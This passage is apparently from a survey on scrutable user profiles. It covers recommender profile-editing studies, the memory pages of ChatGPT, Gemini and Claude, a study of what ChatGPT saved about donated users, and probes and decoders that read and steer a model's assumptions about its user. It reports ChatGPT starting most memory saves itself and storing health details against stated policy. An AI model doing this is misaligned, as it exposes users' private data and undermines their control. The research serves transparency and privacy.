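Penaloza and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate a user editing their profile. In one test, it swapped the user's favourite and least favourite genres. The recommendations shifted as intended, and the shift grew as α rose. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate α, so giving users the most control made recommendations less accurate. In another test, GPT-4 replaced one sentence of the profile with a few words about the plot or themes of a film that the system had ranked between 100th and 500th. With α at 1, the film typically rose by tens of places.

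Requests for more of a genre, such as "More action movies", worked, but requests for less were harder because mentioning a genre at all tended to raise it in the recommendations. Penaloza and colleagues worked around this by subtracting the text vector instead of adding it, so something else has to recognise the request as negative first.

Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, tested edits on a much wider range of subjects. They used 19 film genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies", and added a sentence to the profile asking for more or less of each. The system then ranked 100 films, half of which fitted the subject. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen film that fits ranks above one that doesn't. With 50 films of each kind, multiplying the change in AUC by 50 gives the average number of places that the fitting films moved:

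| Ranking method and subject | Asked for more | Asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, all subjects | up 2.4 | down 1.3 |
| Text similarity, all subjects | up 3.2 | **up 2.4** |
| Language model, genres | up 5.5 | down 3.3 |
| Language model, content warnings | up 1.6 | down 0.8 |
| Language model given the right labels, content warnings | up 6.1 | down 8.6 |

The second method turns the profile and each film's description into vectors and recommends the closest matches. When the profile included a request for fewer films of a certain kind, the method moved those films up the ranking instead of down, probably because a sentence like "does not want to see war films" still mentions war films, which puts its vector close to theirs.

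The language model moved films in the right direction on average, but not far. Asking to avoid films in which a dog dies lowered them by about a twentieth of a place. The ranker had only each film's title and a short description, which often won't mention the dog. When Zhou and colleagues added labels showing which films a warning applied to, the effect of asking for fewer such films grew about tenfold. Much of the weakness therefore came from missing information about the films. Even a clear edit that the system interprets correctly will do little if nobody has recorded the relevant fact about the items.

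Having a language model rewrite the whole profile worked better than adding one sentence to it, possibly because the old text left in place could still contradict the new request. Zhou and colleagues also set aside 53 other content warnings because the model often refused or misinterpreted the edit.

These systems had some ability to match people to films, but a profile can be the only information a system has about a person and still barely affect which films it ranks first. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict a person's rating of a film from their profile and the film's title. Its typical error on Amazon film reviews was 0.944 stars, against 0.925 for matrix factorisation, so using text seemed to reduce accuracy very little. When the researchers added a liking for a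 new feature to 200 profiles, more films with that feature appeared in the top ten.

In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), Noah Mamie and Laurin van den Bergh obtained nearly the same accuracy and then examined the effects of editing a profile. They rewrote the profile of a romantic comedy fan to make crime the favourite genre. Predicted ratings rose by an average of 0.086 stars for crime films and 0.059 for romances, which still had the higher average. Crime films climbed about four places in a list of 330, which could easily have been due to chance.

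To see why, split the predicted rating into three parts:

rating = viewer's part + film's part + part that depends on both

The viewer's part is the same for every film, so it can't affect the order of the films. Only the last part can make one person's ranking different from another's, and it accounted for 16% of the variation in predictions, or 4% when the model had only titles. The edit had mostly changed the viewer's part, so the new profile in effect described a more generous rater.

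The cause was probably the training data. Every example was a film the person had chosen and reviewed, so the model never had to learn that a crime fan would skip a romance. It could do well by learning who gives high ratings and which films receive them. The usual accuracy test had the same weakness, because the model only had to rank films the person had already picked. A version that replaced the profile with *other people's* reviews of the film, and so had no information about the viewer, scored slightly higher on ranking (0.934 against 0.928).

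In a harder test with 200 viewers, the researchers mixed one film each viewer had liked with 99 that the viewer had never reviewed. Random guessing would put the liked film at the 50th percentile on average. The profile model did little better, putting it at the 54th with titles and the 51st with descriptions. Ranking by popularity put it at the 70th, and a matrix method trained to rank films put it at the 81st.

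The edit test in the reproduction used only one invented profile, in three versions, so it is weak evidence on its own. The ranking test is stronger because it covers 200 real viewers, and it supports the same conclusion. Ramos and colleagues may still have measured a real effect, since a small change in scores can alter a top ten. But their accuracy figures are poor evidence that a profile can replace a vector. The TEARS figures are better evidence because its training compares the items a person liked with the rest of the catalogue.

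### Telling a profile from a description

A company could also let a hidden vector choose all the recommendations and have a language model write a description of the user afterwards. Balog and colleagues distinguish transparency, an honest account of how a system selects its recommendations, from justification, a plausible account that may be unrelated to the selection. A justification such as "You like melancholy folk music" may be true of a listener even if no part of the system uses the sentence.

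Users increasingly see profiles written in ordinary language. Spotify launched Taste Profile, which shows listeners what the service has learned about their tastes and lets them change it (The Next Web, 2026). Tom's Guide's *Spotify just handed you the keys to your taste profile* gives the example of someone training for a marathon who asks for more high-energy music. That person can't tell from reading the profile whether its sentences help choose the songs, and a chatbot user can't tell from reading a memory summary whether it helps shape the replies.

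A counterfactual test can tell the two apart:

1. Rank a fixed set of items twice without changing anything, to see how much the order varies by itself.
2. Delete one sentence from the profile, keep the person's history and all other inputs the same, and rank the items again.
3. Compare the movement of items the sentence is about with the movement of the rest.
4. Repeat the test with a rewording that keeps the meaning, and then with a different person's whole profile.

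| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Even another person's profile changes nothing | The text is a description written afterwards |
| All scores change by the same amount | The system uses the text but doesn't match it to items |
| Items move towards a subject the text rejects | The system responds to the topic and ignores the "not" |
| A rewording moves items as much as the deletion does | The system is reacting to the wording |
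| The relevant items move the right way and the rest stay put | The profile works as a person would expect |

A test of whether a profile affects what the service does should include deleting an existing sentence as well as adding a new one. The service might treat an added "more jazz" as a command while ignoring the sentences already in the profile. Adding text would then make the profile appear to work, even though deleting "loves country music" would have no effect.

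Listeners can only approximate this test on their own accounts because their history keeps growing while they try it, but the company can keep the history fixed. The company can also report how much the text influences recommendations, which can vary in a mixed system. TEARS would fail the test at α = 0, and at a low α it might pass only when the edit was large.

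## What companies' profile pages show and leave out

Researchers compared profile pages with the behaviour of the systems behind them years before chatbots had memories. Google's Ad Settings page listed the interests and demographic details Google had inferred about a person and let that person edit them. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) introduced a program called AdFisher to test whether that list matched the ads Google served.

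AdFisher opened many browsers with no history, each simulating a new user, and randomly split them into two groups. One group visited websites on a chosen subject, or changed an entry in Ad Settings, and the other did not. It then collected the ads each browser received on a news site and trained a classifier to predict a browser's group from its ads. If the classifier did better than chance on browsers it had not trained on, the visits or the edit must have changed the ads, because random assignment left no other systematic difference between the groups.

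When one group of browsers visited websites about substance abuse, they began to receive ads for a rehabilitation centre, but their Ad Settings pages stayed the same. One possible cause is remarketing, in which an advertiser pays to reach people who have already visited its site. Remarketing doesn't require Google to record an interest, so the page could have listed interests accurately and still left out the sensitive browsing that affected the ads.

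Editing the page did change which ads appeared. Removing an interest in dating reduced the number of dating ads. Setting the gender to female instead of male led to fewer ads for a service promising highly paid executive jobs, although the researchers couldn't tell whether Google, the advertisers or other people's clicks were responsible.

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, checked Facebook more directly by buying ads themselves. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the ads they saw and the text behind the button "Why am I seeing this?" The researchers then aimed their own ads at the volunteers, so they could compare the attributes they had chosen with Facebook's explanation.

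Facebook's explanation for an ad named at most one of the attributes the researchers had picked, and it tended to be the most common one. If an advertiser targeted people who were interested in a particular illness and also used a popular type of phone, the explanation might mention only the phone. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive choice by adding an ordinary one. Some explanations also mentioned characteristics the researchers had not picked. Facebook's separate page of the attributes it held about each person left out those it got from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information.

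### How ChatGPT's memory works

ChatGPT has counterparts to both of Facebook's displays. Its memory summary describes what ChatGPT holds about a person, and a list called Sources under some responses shows which personal information ChatGPT used in them.

The memory behind these displays has changed a lot since OpenAI launched it in April 2024. At first, ChatGPT wrote short notes, called saved memories, during conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT decided when to write one based on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. ChatGPT lost whatever it hadn't written down, and its notes went out of date.

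In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of dreaming, a background process that draws memories from past chats and can pick up things people mention in passing. OpenAI ran this first version alongside the saved notes because it wasn't good enough to work alone. The whole memory system is now based on the June 2026 version, which OpenAI says did better than both earlier designs in its own evaluations. People can switch back to the explicit list of notes where that option is available.

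Dreaming also updates what it has already written. After the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", which fixes much of the staleness problem. But the update may be based only on the date having passed. If the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, Dreaming would replace a correct record of the plan with a false claim that the trip happened, which no message supports. Google has seen a similar mistake in Gemini. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), the model often treats a confirmation email as proof that someone attended an event and misses the later cancellation.

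Dreaming makes memories harder to check because a single sentence may draw on a dozen chats, whereas a saved note comes from one moment in one chat. A reader would need all of those chats to judge whether the sentence is fair. The controls OpenAI lists for the summary let people correct it but don't include a link from each sentence to the chats behind it. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for more detail on a subject.

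When a response has used personal context, Sources may list the past chat, saved memory, custom instruction, file or email that contributed, and the user can often open it. Sources can therefore show evidence that the summary leaves out, but may not show the conclusion ChatGPT drew from it. The host from the lentil example might see "vegan" in the summary and, under a recipe, a link to the chat about Saturday's dinner. The host would then have to work out that "vegan" came from a misreading of that chat.

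According to OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT*, neither the summary nor the list of sources is complete. The summary "may omit details that are less relevant" or unsuited to it, as well as details from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The list of sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response."

A remembered detail could affect a restaurant search without appearing in either display. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use remembered details, including dietary preferences, to write a better web search query. If it added "vegan" to a host's query, every restaurant in the answer could be vegan without the answer mentioning diet. The host might suspect that a memory was involved only if the entry appeared under Sources. Neither display covers the assumptions in the model's activations.

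These admissions are useful, but they don't show how much is missing. Outside researchers could learn something about this by adapting AdFisher's method. They could give two groups of new accounts the same chats except for one message, wait for dreaming to run, and ask both groups the same questions. If the answers differed but the summaries did not, the message would be affecting responses without appearing on the page.

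### What each ChatGPT control does

Several of ChatGPT's controls sound alike but act on different things. The same fact can appear in a chat, in a saved memory made from that chat and in the summary, and removing it from one doesn't necessarily remove it from the others.

| Control | What it does | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Typing a correction in the summary | Changes what ChatGPT remembers | The original chat |
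| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references to the information | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deleting a saved memory | Stops future personalisation from that entry | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Deleting a chat | Removes the conversation | Any separate saved memory made from it |
| Turning off "Reference chat history" | Schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
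| "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes the information shown in the summary and switches memory off | The chats |
| Turning memory off | Stops ordinary personalisation | The chats, from which ChatGPT may build new memories if the user turns it on again |
| Disconnecting an app | Stops future access to the app | Past chats that already used its content |

"Don't mention this again" is the easiest option to misunderstand. It is a request about behaviour, so it suits a divorced person who doesn't want ChatGPT to keep bringing up their former partner, but not someone who wants the information deleted. The word "reduces" is also weaker than "stops", and the option doesn't rule out ChatGPT using a fact without mentioning it.

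To remove something completely, a user has to find every copy. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then remove the information from the summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. The host would have to delete the Saturday chat, including its three recipes, and perhaps disconnect an email account containing the friend's message "remember I'm vegan!"

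That is an odd remedy for the host, because the Saturday message was true and only the conclusion drawn from it was wrong. In Personis, the host could have kept the message as evidence and objected to the rule that interpreted it. The closest thing in ChatGPT is a written correction such as "I eat meat; it's my friend who is vegan", which at least gives the system the missing distinction. If the host only deleted the sentence from the summary, the background process could still read the misleading chat.

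"Delete and turn off memory" deletes the remembered information shown in the summary, but the summary may not show everything, and the option's description doesn't cover the rest. Even with memory off, OpenAI may still use limited personal context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, and users can't switch this off through the personalisation settings.

A user can also keep a conversation out of memory by starting a temporary chat, which never creates or updates memories. Its "Unpersonalized" setting, which the user has to choose before the conversation begins, also prevents it from using existing memories. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes a regular one and memory can use it. The host could have asked for the vegan recipes in a temporary chat, but few people planning a dinner would expect to need one.

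### Gemini's memory summary

Google introduced a similar page for its Gemini chatbot in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the page sorts personal details into categories such as background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit the text, remove details and view a history of changes. Google says the page is limited to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere.

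The details can come from connected apps as well as chats, so an entry may be based on something the person never told Gemini. Venkatachary gives the example of someone who buys a brother heavy metal concert tickets for his birthday. Gemini finds the receipt in the buyer's email and starts suggesting concerts. The buyer could delete "likes heavy metal" from the summary, but the receipt would still be in the inbox.

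Gemini gives only patchy help to someone who wants to know where that entry came from. On its product page, Google says that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used from connected sources, and that users can ask if it doesn't. An older Google help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, describes a label that appears under a response when Gemini has used facts the person asked it to save, but warns that Gemini may display the label by mistake.

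People can also ask Gemini what information it used, and 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) suggests the follow-up question "Did you use any info from past chats". The reply is also generated text, though, and not necessarily a record of what Gemini retrieved. Venkatachary also warns that people who ask Gemini for their personal information may not see all of it, because Gemini may not have retrieved everything relevant.

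Corrections can fail too. In another of Venkatachary's examples, a user tells Gemini "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. He wrote this ten months before the memory summary came out. A written entry that the user can reread may work better than a remark in a chat, but it won't help if the model doesn't use it when answering.

In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, written for *Android Authority*, Megan Ellis (2026) reports asking Gemini to remove a recorded fact, that she had two cats. Afterwards Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it still had a record that she had changed something about cats in her summary. If the deleted fact had been a pregnancy, a record that the user had removed something about pregnancy would give away much of what they wanted to hide. This was a single test, so it doesn't show how often such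 traces remain or how long they last.

Removing a detail from the summary doesn't delete the underlying data. Ellis notes that to delete everything, a person has to turn off memory, delete their chats and switch off a setting called Keep activity. Even then, Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Deleting Gemini activity doesn't delete data in other Google services, such as YouTube.

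### Claude's editable memory

Anthropic also replaced the memory system of its chatbot, Claude, in 2026. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that the company moved users to the new version and let them export their old memory until 9 September. Users who thought Claude had forgotten something could then compare the exported copy with the new entries.

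MemoryPlugin's *How Claude Remembers You Now*, a software vendor's guide, describes a page in Claude's settings that lists every memory entry by category. Users can select an entry to see its summary and details, and type changes or removals into a box. If the list is as complete as the guide says, it is easier to check than ChatGPT's high-level view, because anything missing from the list would also be missing from Claude's memory. Claude can also search past conversations when a user asks it to, so the host could look for the chat about the dinner. This helps with tracing an error, but the host has to guess what to look for.

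Claude treats sensitive subjects differently from the other two. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a setting that allows Claude to save information about them. While the setting is on, a notice appears each time Claude saves something sensitive, so the user can object while they still remember what they said. The setting doesn't apply to anything from before the user turned it on. Even with it on, Claude doesn't save some information, including government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Google's approach is less visible. According to Venkatachary, its model is meant to avoid making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health.

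People can stop Claude from generating memories by pausing the feature or resetting it. Anthropic warns that a reset is permanent, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project, which can prevent a true fact from turning up where it doesn't belong. For example, a landlord who keeps a holiday rental in its own project is less likely to hear about the rental's refund policy when booking a restaurant. ChatGPT has a similar project-only option.

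| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the page lists | A high-level summary, or separate notes in the older version | Details grouped by subject | Entries grouped by category, each with details |
| How a user can look for an origin | Sources under some responses | Labels or explanations in some responses, or asking Gemini | Asking Claude to search past chats |
| How a user can make changes | Type a correction, or highlight the text and correct it | Edit the text or type a request | Type a request |
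| What deletion reaches | The remembered item; chats, files and emails need separate deletion | The remembered detail; chats and other Google services need separate deletion | Single entries, or the whole memory through a permanent reset |

All three companies make it fairly easy to change a profile. They do much less to show where an entry came from.

### What ChatGPT had saved about 65 people

Company documents describe how memory should work. The best evidence of what it has stored in practice comes from a 2026 paper by Dash, Wu and colleagues. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* studied 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it to research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Most lived in Europe or the United States, and 58 were men.

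The exported files recorded each time ChatGPT used its memory tool, so the researchers could match each entry to the user message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people, an average of about 32 for each of the 65. In conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, it did so after roughly one message in eleven.

These were the older kind of saved memory, from before the June 2026 redesign, so the percentages below may not hold for the current system. The method might not transfer either, because a sentence that dreaming produces from many chats has no single message before it.

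Dash and colleagues searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 of the messages that led to an entry contained such a request, so ChatGPT had started the other 96% itself. A word search will miss some requests, such as "from now on, use metric units", so the share ChatGPT started may be a little lower. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that the system waited for strong cues, unless cues much weaker than an instruction were enough.

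**Personal data.** The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the entries and the definitions in the European privacy law. It labelled 28% of the entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing the specially protected kind, which includes health, religion and ethnic origin. Health was the most common protected subject, and 35% of the participants had something about their health in memory. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save such information unless the user asked.

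Two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand to check GPT-4o's labels. They agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. That 26% disagreement rate is nearly as large as the 28% figure the labels are meant to support, so the figure is a rough estimate. The legal definition of personal data is also much broader, covering almost anything a company stores about an identifiable customer. The 28% is better read as the share of entries that contain details such as a name, or facts about someone's economic or social circumstances.

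**Psychological content.** GPT-4o also labelled entries for seven kinds of mental state, including emotions, beliefs and intentions, then checked its labels in a second pass. It found at least one kind in 52% of entries. These labels are more reliable, since the researchers agreed with each other 96% of the time and with the model 93% of the time.

Some of these entries are intimate, such as one about a user feeling lonely despite having friends and family. But nearly three-quarters of the psychological entries contain a "desire", a category that includes preferences and goals as well as deep wishes. A note that someone wants shorter answers would count. Since the feature is meant to remember preferences, the 52% doesn't mean that half of ChatGPT's notes recorded users' inner lives.

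### How well the entries matched the conversations

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the entries as directly grounded in what the user had said. This figure needs care, because it measures shared words. For each entry, the researchers calculated the fraction of its words that also appeared in the user's text. The average rose as they compared the entry with more material:

| Material compared with the entry | Average overlap |
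|---|---|
| The message just before it | 47% |
| That message and the user's earlier ones in the conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus earlier memories from that conversation | 70% |
| The user's full history | 84% |

An entry can score well on this measure and still be wrong. Suppose the host wrote, "A vegan friend is coming to dinner on Saturday. Can you give me three recipes?" and ChatGPT saved "User is vegan." Two of the entry's three words, "is" and "vegan", appear in the message, so the overlap is 67%. The full history also includes earlier memories, many of which begin with "User", so the overlap with the full history would probably be 100%. Stock phrases like this may account for some of the rise from 47% to 84%.

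A second test is more informative. GPT-4o read each entry alongside the user's history and judged whether the entry followed from it. A judge that can see the Saturday message has at least a chance of noticing who the vegan is. GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as stated directly or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Two researchers checked 50 of the ratings and agreed with the model about 94% of the time.

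The last two groups total about 185 entries, or nearly three per person. For one entry, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is a fair guess, but the request might have been for someone else's playlist. Not all of the 185 are ChatGPT's mistakes, because some came from uploaded files that the judge couldn't see. The test also only compares entries with conversations, so if a guest had typed "I'm vegan" on the host's account, an entry saying the host is vegan would have received the top rating.

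### Warning people before they send a message

A temporary chat keeps a conversation out of memory only if the user thinks to start one. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool meant to catch revealing messages before they reach ChatGPT. It predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message, warns the user if that information is sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

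The tool uses open language models with 20 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers either trained the models on about 87 entries from five people or showed them ten examples. Two researchers compared the predicted entries with the real ones and judged 78% to be very similar with training and 84% with examples alone. When the models predicted an entry for every message, not just the ones ChatGPT had acted on, the share of entries containing personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. ChatGPT had therefore left out a good deal of sensitive material that it could have saved.

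To test the rewording, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the original or the reworded version of each of about 36 messages revealed less about the user. It chose the reworded version in 94% of cases for the trained model and 100% for the model with examples. The researchers judged that 87% of the trained model's rewordings and 91% of the other model's still served the user's purpose. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small, and a reworded message can reveal less than the original and still reveal a lot. The comparison also didn't measure whether ChatGPT would stop saving a memory. Someone who asks for strategies for quitting cannabis may well still end up with an entry about cannabis.

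Removing personal details can also make a wrong inference more likely. If the host's message were shortened to "What are three good vegan dinner recipes?", it would no longer reveal anything about the friend or the Saturday dinner, but it would also lose the only words showing that the host wasn't the vegan.

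## Reading a language model's internal picture of its user

A chatbot can form assumptions about a user from the wording of the conversation, even with its memory switched off. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model infers that the person is French, though they never stated a nationality, and gives the rate for the euro.

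Before such an assumption affects an answer, researchers can look for it only in the model's activations. They read the activations either with probes, each built to detect one attribute chosen in advance, or with a *decoder*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

### TalkTuner's probes

TalkTuner is the dashboard that Chen and colleagues built, and its probes read the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta.

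Training a probe requires conversations in which the user's attributes are known. Chen and colleagues had language models write them, playing users of a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. They ran each conversation through the chatbot model and recorded the activations at one point in the text. The probe then learned to predict the attribute from those numbers:

p = σ(θ · x + b)

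Here x is the list of activations, θ is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product θ · x is the sum of the matching entries multiplied together, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b until p is high for, say, female users and low for everyone else. An attribute with several values, such as age group, needs a set of weights for each value.

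A trained probe needs so little computation that the dashboard can update its percentages after every message.

Changing an attribute, which researchers call *steering*, uses the same kind of weights in reverse. The list θ is also a direction in the space of activations, and the dashboard can add a multiple of it while the model writes its answer:

x′ = x + αθ

If θ has length 1, this adds exactly α to θ · x. Suppose the total inside σ was −2, so the probe gave a 12% chance that the user was female. With α = 4, the total becomes 2 and the probability rises to 88%. This rise follows from the arithmetic and would occur even if the model made no use of that direction. To show that the model uses it, the model's answers must change too, as they did in TalkTuner. Chen and colleagues controlled the answers better with a second set of probes, trained at a different point in the conversation, although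 these predicted the attributes less accurately than the first set.

TalkTuner's reading probes were 94% to 98% accurate. To check how much of that accuracy depends on the activations, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained an ordinary text classifier on the same conversations, using only short sequences from the text. The classifier scored 92% to 98%, and all of TalkTuner's reading probes fell within its margin of error.

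Garg proposes rating a probe by how much of the available room it uses:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the accuracy achieved using simple features of the text, and the ceiling is the best accuracy possible. If the floor is 92% and the ceiling is 100%, a probe that scores 94% has closed a quarter of the gap between them. Probes for other subjects do much better. When researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and tested them on a different kind of statement, the probes scored about 97%, while a text classifier did no better than guessing.

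TalkTuner's accuracy is hard to interpret because the role-played users revealed their traits in what they wrote. Garg concludes that the scores don't show whether the model has an internal picture of the user. Garg did not test the steering results, which are separate evidence.

### Names, jobs and tastes

A harder test is to train a probe on one kind of wording and try it on another. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, ran this test on four open models of 1 to 24 billion parameters. Their probes cover gender, race and class, but not age or education.

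The probes were trained on 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users said outright whether they were male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor. Each dialogue also mentioned someone with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A dietary probe would need similar examples to handle a host whose friend is vegan. Without them, it might respond to the word "vegan" even when the word described someone other than the user.

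The probes scored above 0.98 on the three larger models and above 0.92 on the smallest. (The measure is AUC, here the chance that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other.) High scores are no surprise when users state the answer, so the researchers then applied the same probes to messages that contained only a name, a job or a taste:

- **Names.** On Magistral, a French model, the probes separated common male and female first names with an AUC of 0.989. For surnames common among Black and White Americans, the AUC was 0.984.
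- **Jobs.** The larger the share of women in an occupation, the more "female" the activations for a user who mentioned having that job. The correlation was between 0.79 and 0.87 in the three larger models. The link between a job's wages and the user's apparent class was weaker, at 0.40 to 0.70.
- **Tastes.** A survey had asked 398 Americans to place sports, foods, vehicles and other items on scales such as masculine to feminine. For about 80% of pairs, the activations of GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, put the two items in the same order as people did on gender and race. For class the figure was 68%, and chance would give 50%.

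A classifier that had only learned phrases such as "I'm a woman" could not infer gender from the name Connor, so the models seem to represent a gender suggested by a name much as they represent one the user states. For a man who works as a nanny, treating suggested gender this way produces what Sun and colleagues call a stereotype claim.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also steered the models. As they added more of the race direction, the models' guesses about where the user's parents came from moved between France and Nigeria. The researchers acknowledge that the question relies on a stereotype, but the results show that the models can use the direction, at least when asked to guess.

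### What happens on real conversations

Few real users state their attributes outright. Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes trained on such statements still work on ordinary chats, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To find out what each model assumed about a real user, they asked it multiple-choice questions about that user and treated its answers as the belief the probes should recover.

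The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Each range covers the three models.

| What the probe trained on | Tested on stated attributes | Tested on real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attributes | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Real conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

Probes trained on stated attributes lost more than half their score on real conversations. The other probes had an advantage there because they had trained on the same kind of data, but they also performed much better on unfamiliar data. A dashboard that performs almost perfectly on test conversations could therefore be wrong about many of its users.

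A model may also have only a vague picture of many users. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, probes beat simple baselines only in some later layers, and one model's probes never beat them for education on one of the two datasets. When the researchers asked Kimi, a large Chinese model, to assign users to demographic groups, it did better than always choosing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. A precise percentage on a dashboard would make a vague picture look more definite than it is.

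### How Transluce's decoder works

Each attribute needs its own trained probe, so probes can only reveal assumptions that someone thought to look for. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead trained a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers, so that it could answer open-ended questions about a model's activations in ordinary language.

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, adapted this method to user models. They also changed the decoder's target to the model's *revealed belief*, meaning what the model assumes about the user, judged from its answers to questions that depend on the attribute. They built the decoder in four steps.

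1. **Elicit the belief.** The researchers ask the model something like "What should I wear to my friend's wedding?" If it recommends a dress, it has revealed an assumption about gender. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the answer and chooses which value the first model assumed, with "none of the above" as an option. The researchers average its choices over several answers and several orderings of the options.
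2. **Write the examples.** A dataset called SynthSys covers 80 attributes with 3 to 20 values each. Every example pairs a system prompt (background instructions for the model) with a user message. For example, the system prompt might mention that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user might ask how many calories to eat per day.
3. **Filter them.** An example stays only if the revealed belief matches the system prompt and is stronger than it would be without it. The second condition matters because models have defaults, such as assuming that a user is American. This left 78,964 examples for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 109,514 for one with 70 billion.
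4. **Train the decoder.** The decoder starts as a copy of the model it will read, with a small set of extra weights to train. It receives the activations in place of a row of question marks, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Training rewards answers that match the revealed belief.

The decoder gets activations only from the user's message, not from the system prompt. That message, a question about calories, contains no clue to how often the person exercises. If the decoder answers correctly, the information must have come from the activations, which can carry it because the model processed the system prompt before the question.

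The researchers tested whether the decoder could handle attributes it had never trained on by holding back six: gender, age group, religion, region, employment and marital status.

### Consistency and control

Choi and colleagues test a decoder for *consistency* and *control*. Consistency means that the decoder's answer matches the model's revealed belief. Control means that when researchers edit the activations until the decoder gives a different answer, the model's behaviour changes to match. The second test is needed because a decoder could pass the first by detecting something that only accompanies the belief.

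A realistic test of consistency used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had also answered a survey about themselves. With the smaller Llama model, the decoder matched people's self-reported gender 61% of the time, while the model's answers when asked directly matched it 56% of the time. The decoder matched the model's *revealed belief* about gender 73% of the time.

The gap between 61% and 73% matters more than the gap between 61% and 56%, because it shows that the decoder was closer to the model's assumptions than to the truth, as a tool for inspecting user models should be. The decoder also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on people's actual gender did.

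A score of 73% is still modest for a question with two common answers. It also covers only conversations in which the model assigned the user the same gender in both a Wikipedia-style summary box and an obituary. Many other prompts were useless because they produced the same answer for almost everyone. For example, when the researchers asked for a third-person story about the user, the main character was nearly always female. They found no suitable prompts for other attributes or for the larger model, so in those cases they could compare the decoder only with what people had reported about themselves.

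To test whether the decoder can be used to control the model, the researchers might start with a user the model takes to be Swiss. They write ten questions and answers that describe the user as Lebanese, then adjust the activations in 20 small steps to make the decoder more likely to give those answers. Finally, they put the edited activations back into the original model and see how it responds.

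The researchers tested two decoders, one that read a single middle layer of the model and one that read every layer. Both read the user's attributes about equally well. Steering through the one-layer decoder switched its output to the new value but changed the model's behaviour much less. Steering through the all-layer decoder changed both, and worked best for gender. For other attributes, the behaviour usually changed, but the decoder's output tracked the change less closely.

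The one-layer decoder's failure would be a serious problem in a product, because a user could correct "Swiss" to "Lebanese", see the new value on screen and still get answers meant for someone in Switzerland.

Steering through this decoder required access to every layer, but that access wasn't enough on its own. A third decoder, which read a different set of numbers from all the layers, also failed to control the model. The requirement may not apply to other methods, some of which have steered from a single layer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added their directions at one layer. Holmov and colleagues also steered at one layer, after learning a compressed version of the activations, 128 numbers long, designed for both reading and editing. On Llama 3.1, their edits changed 78% of the model's answers to questions about the targeted attribute. Ordinary steering on the full activations changed 21%,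 and random edits of the same size changed 13%.

On average, their edits also changed answers about untargeted attributes 37% of the time. Someone who used such a tool to correct the gender the model assumed might also change the income or education it assumed, and would need to check the rest of the profile afterwards.

### A decoder that works from a short list of concepts

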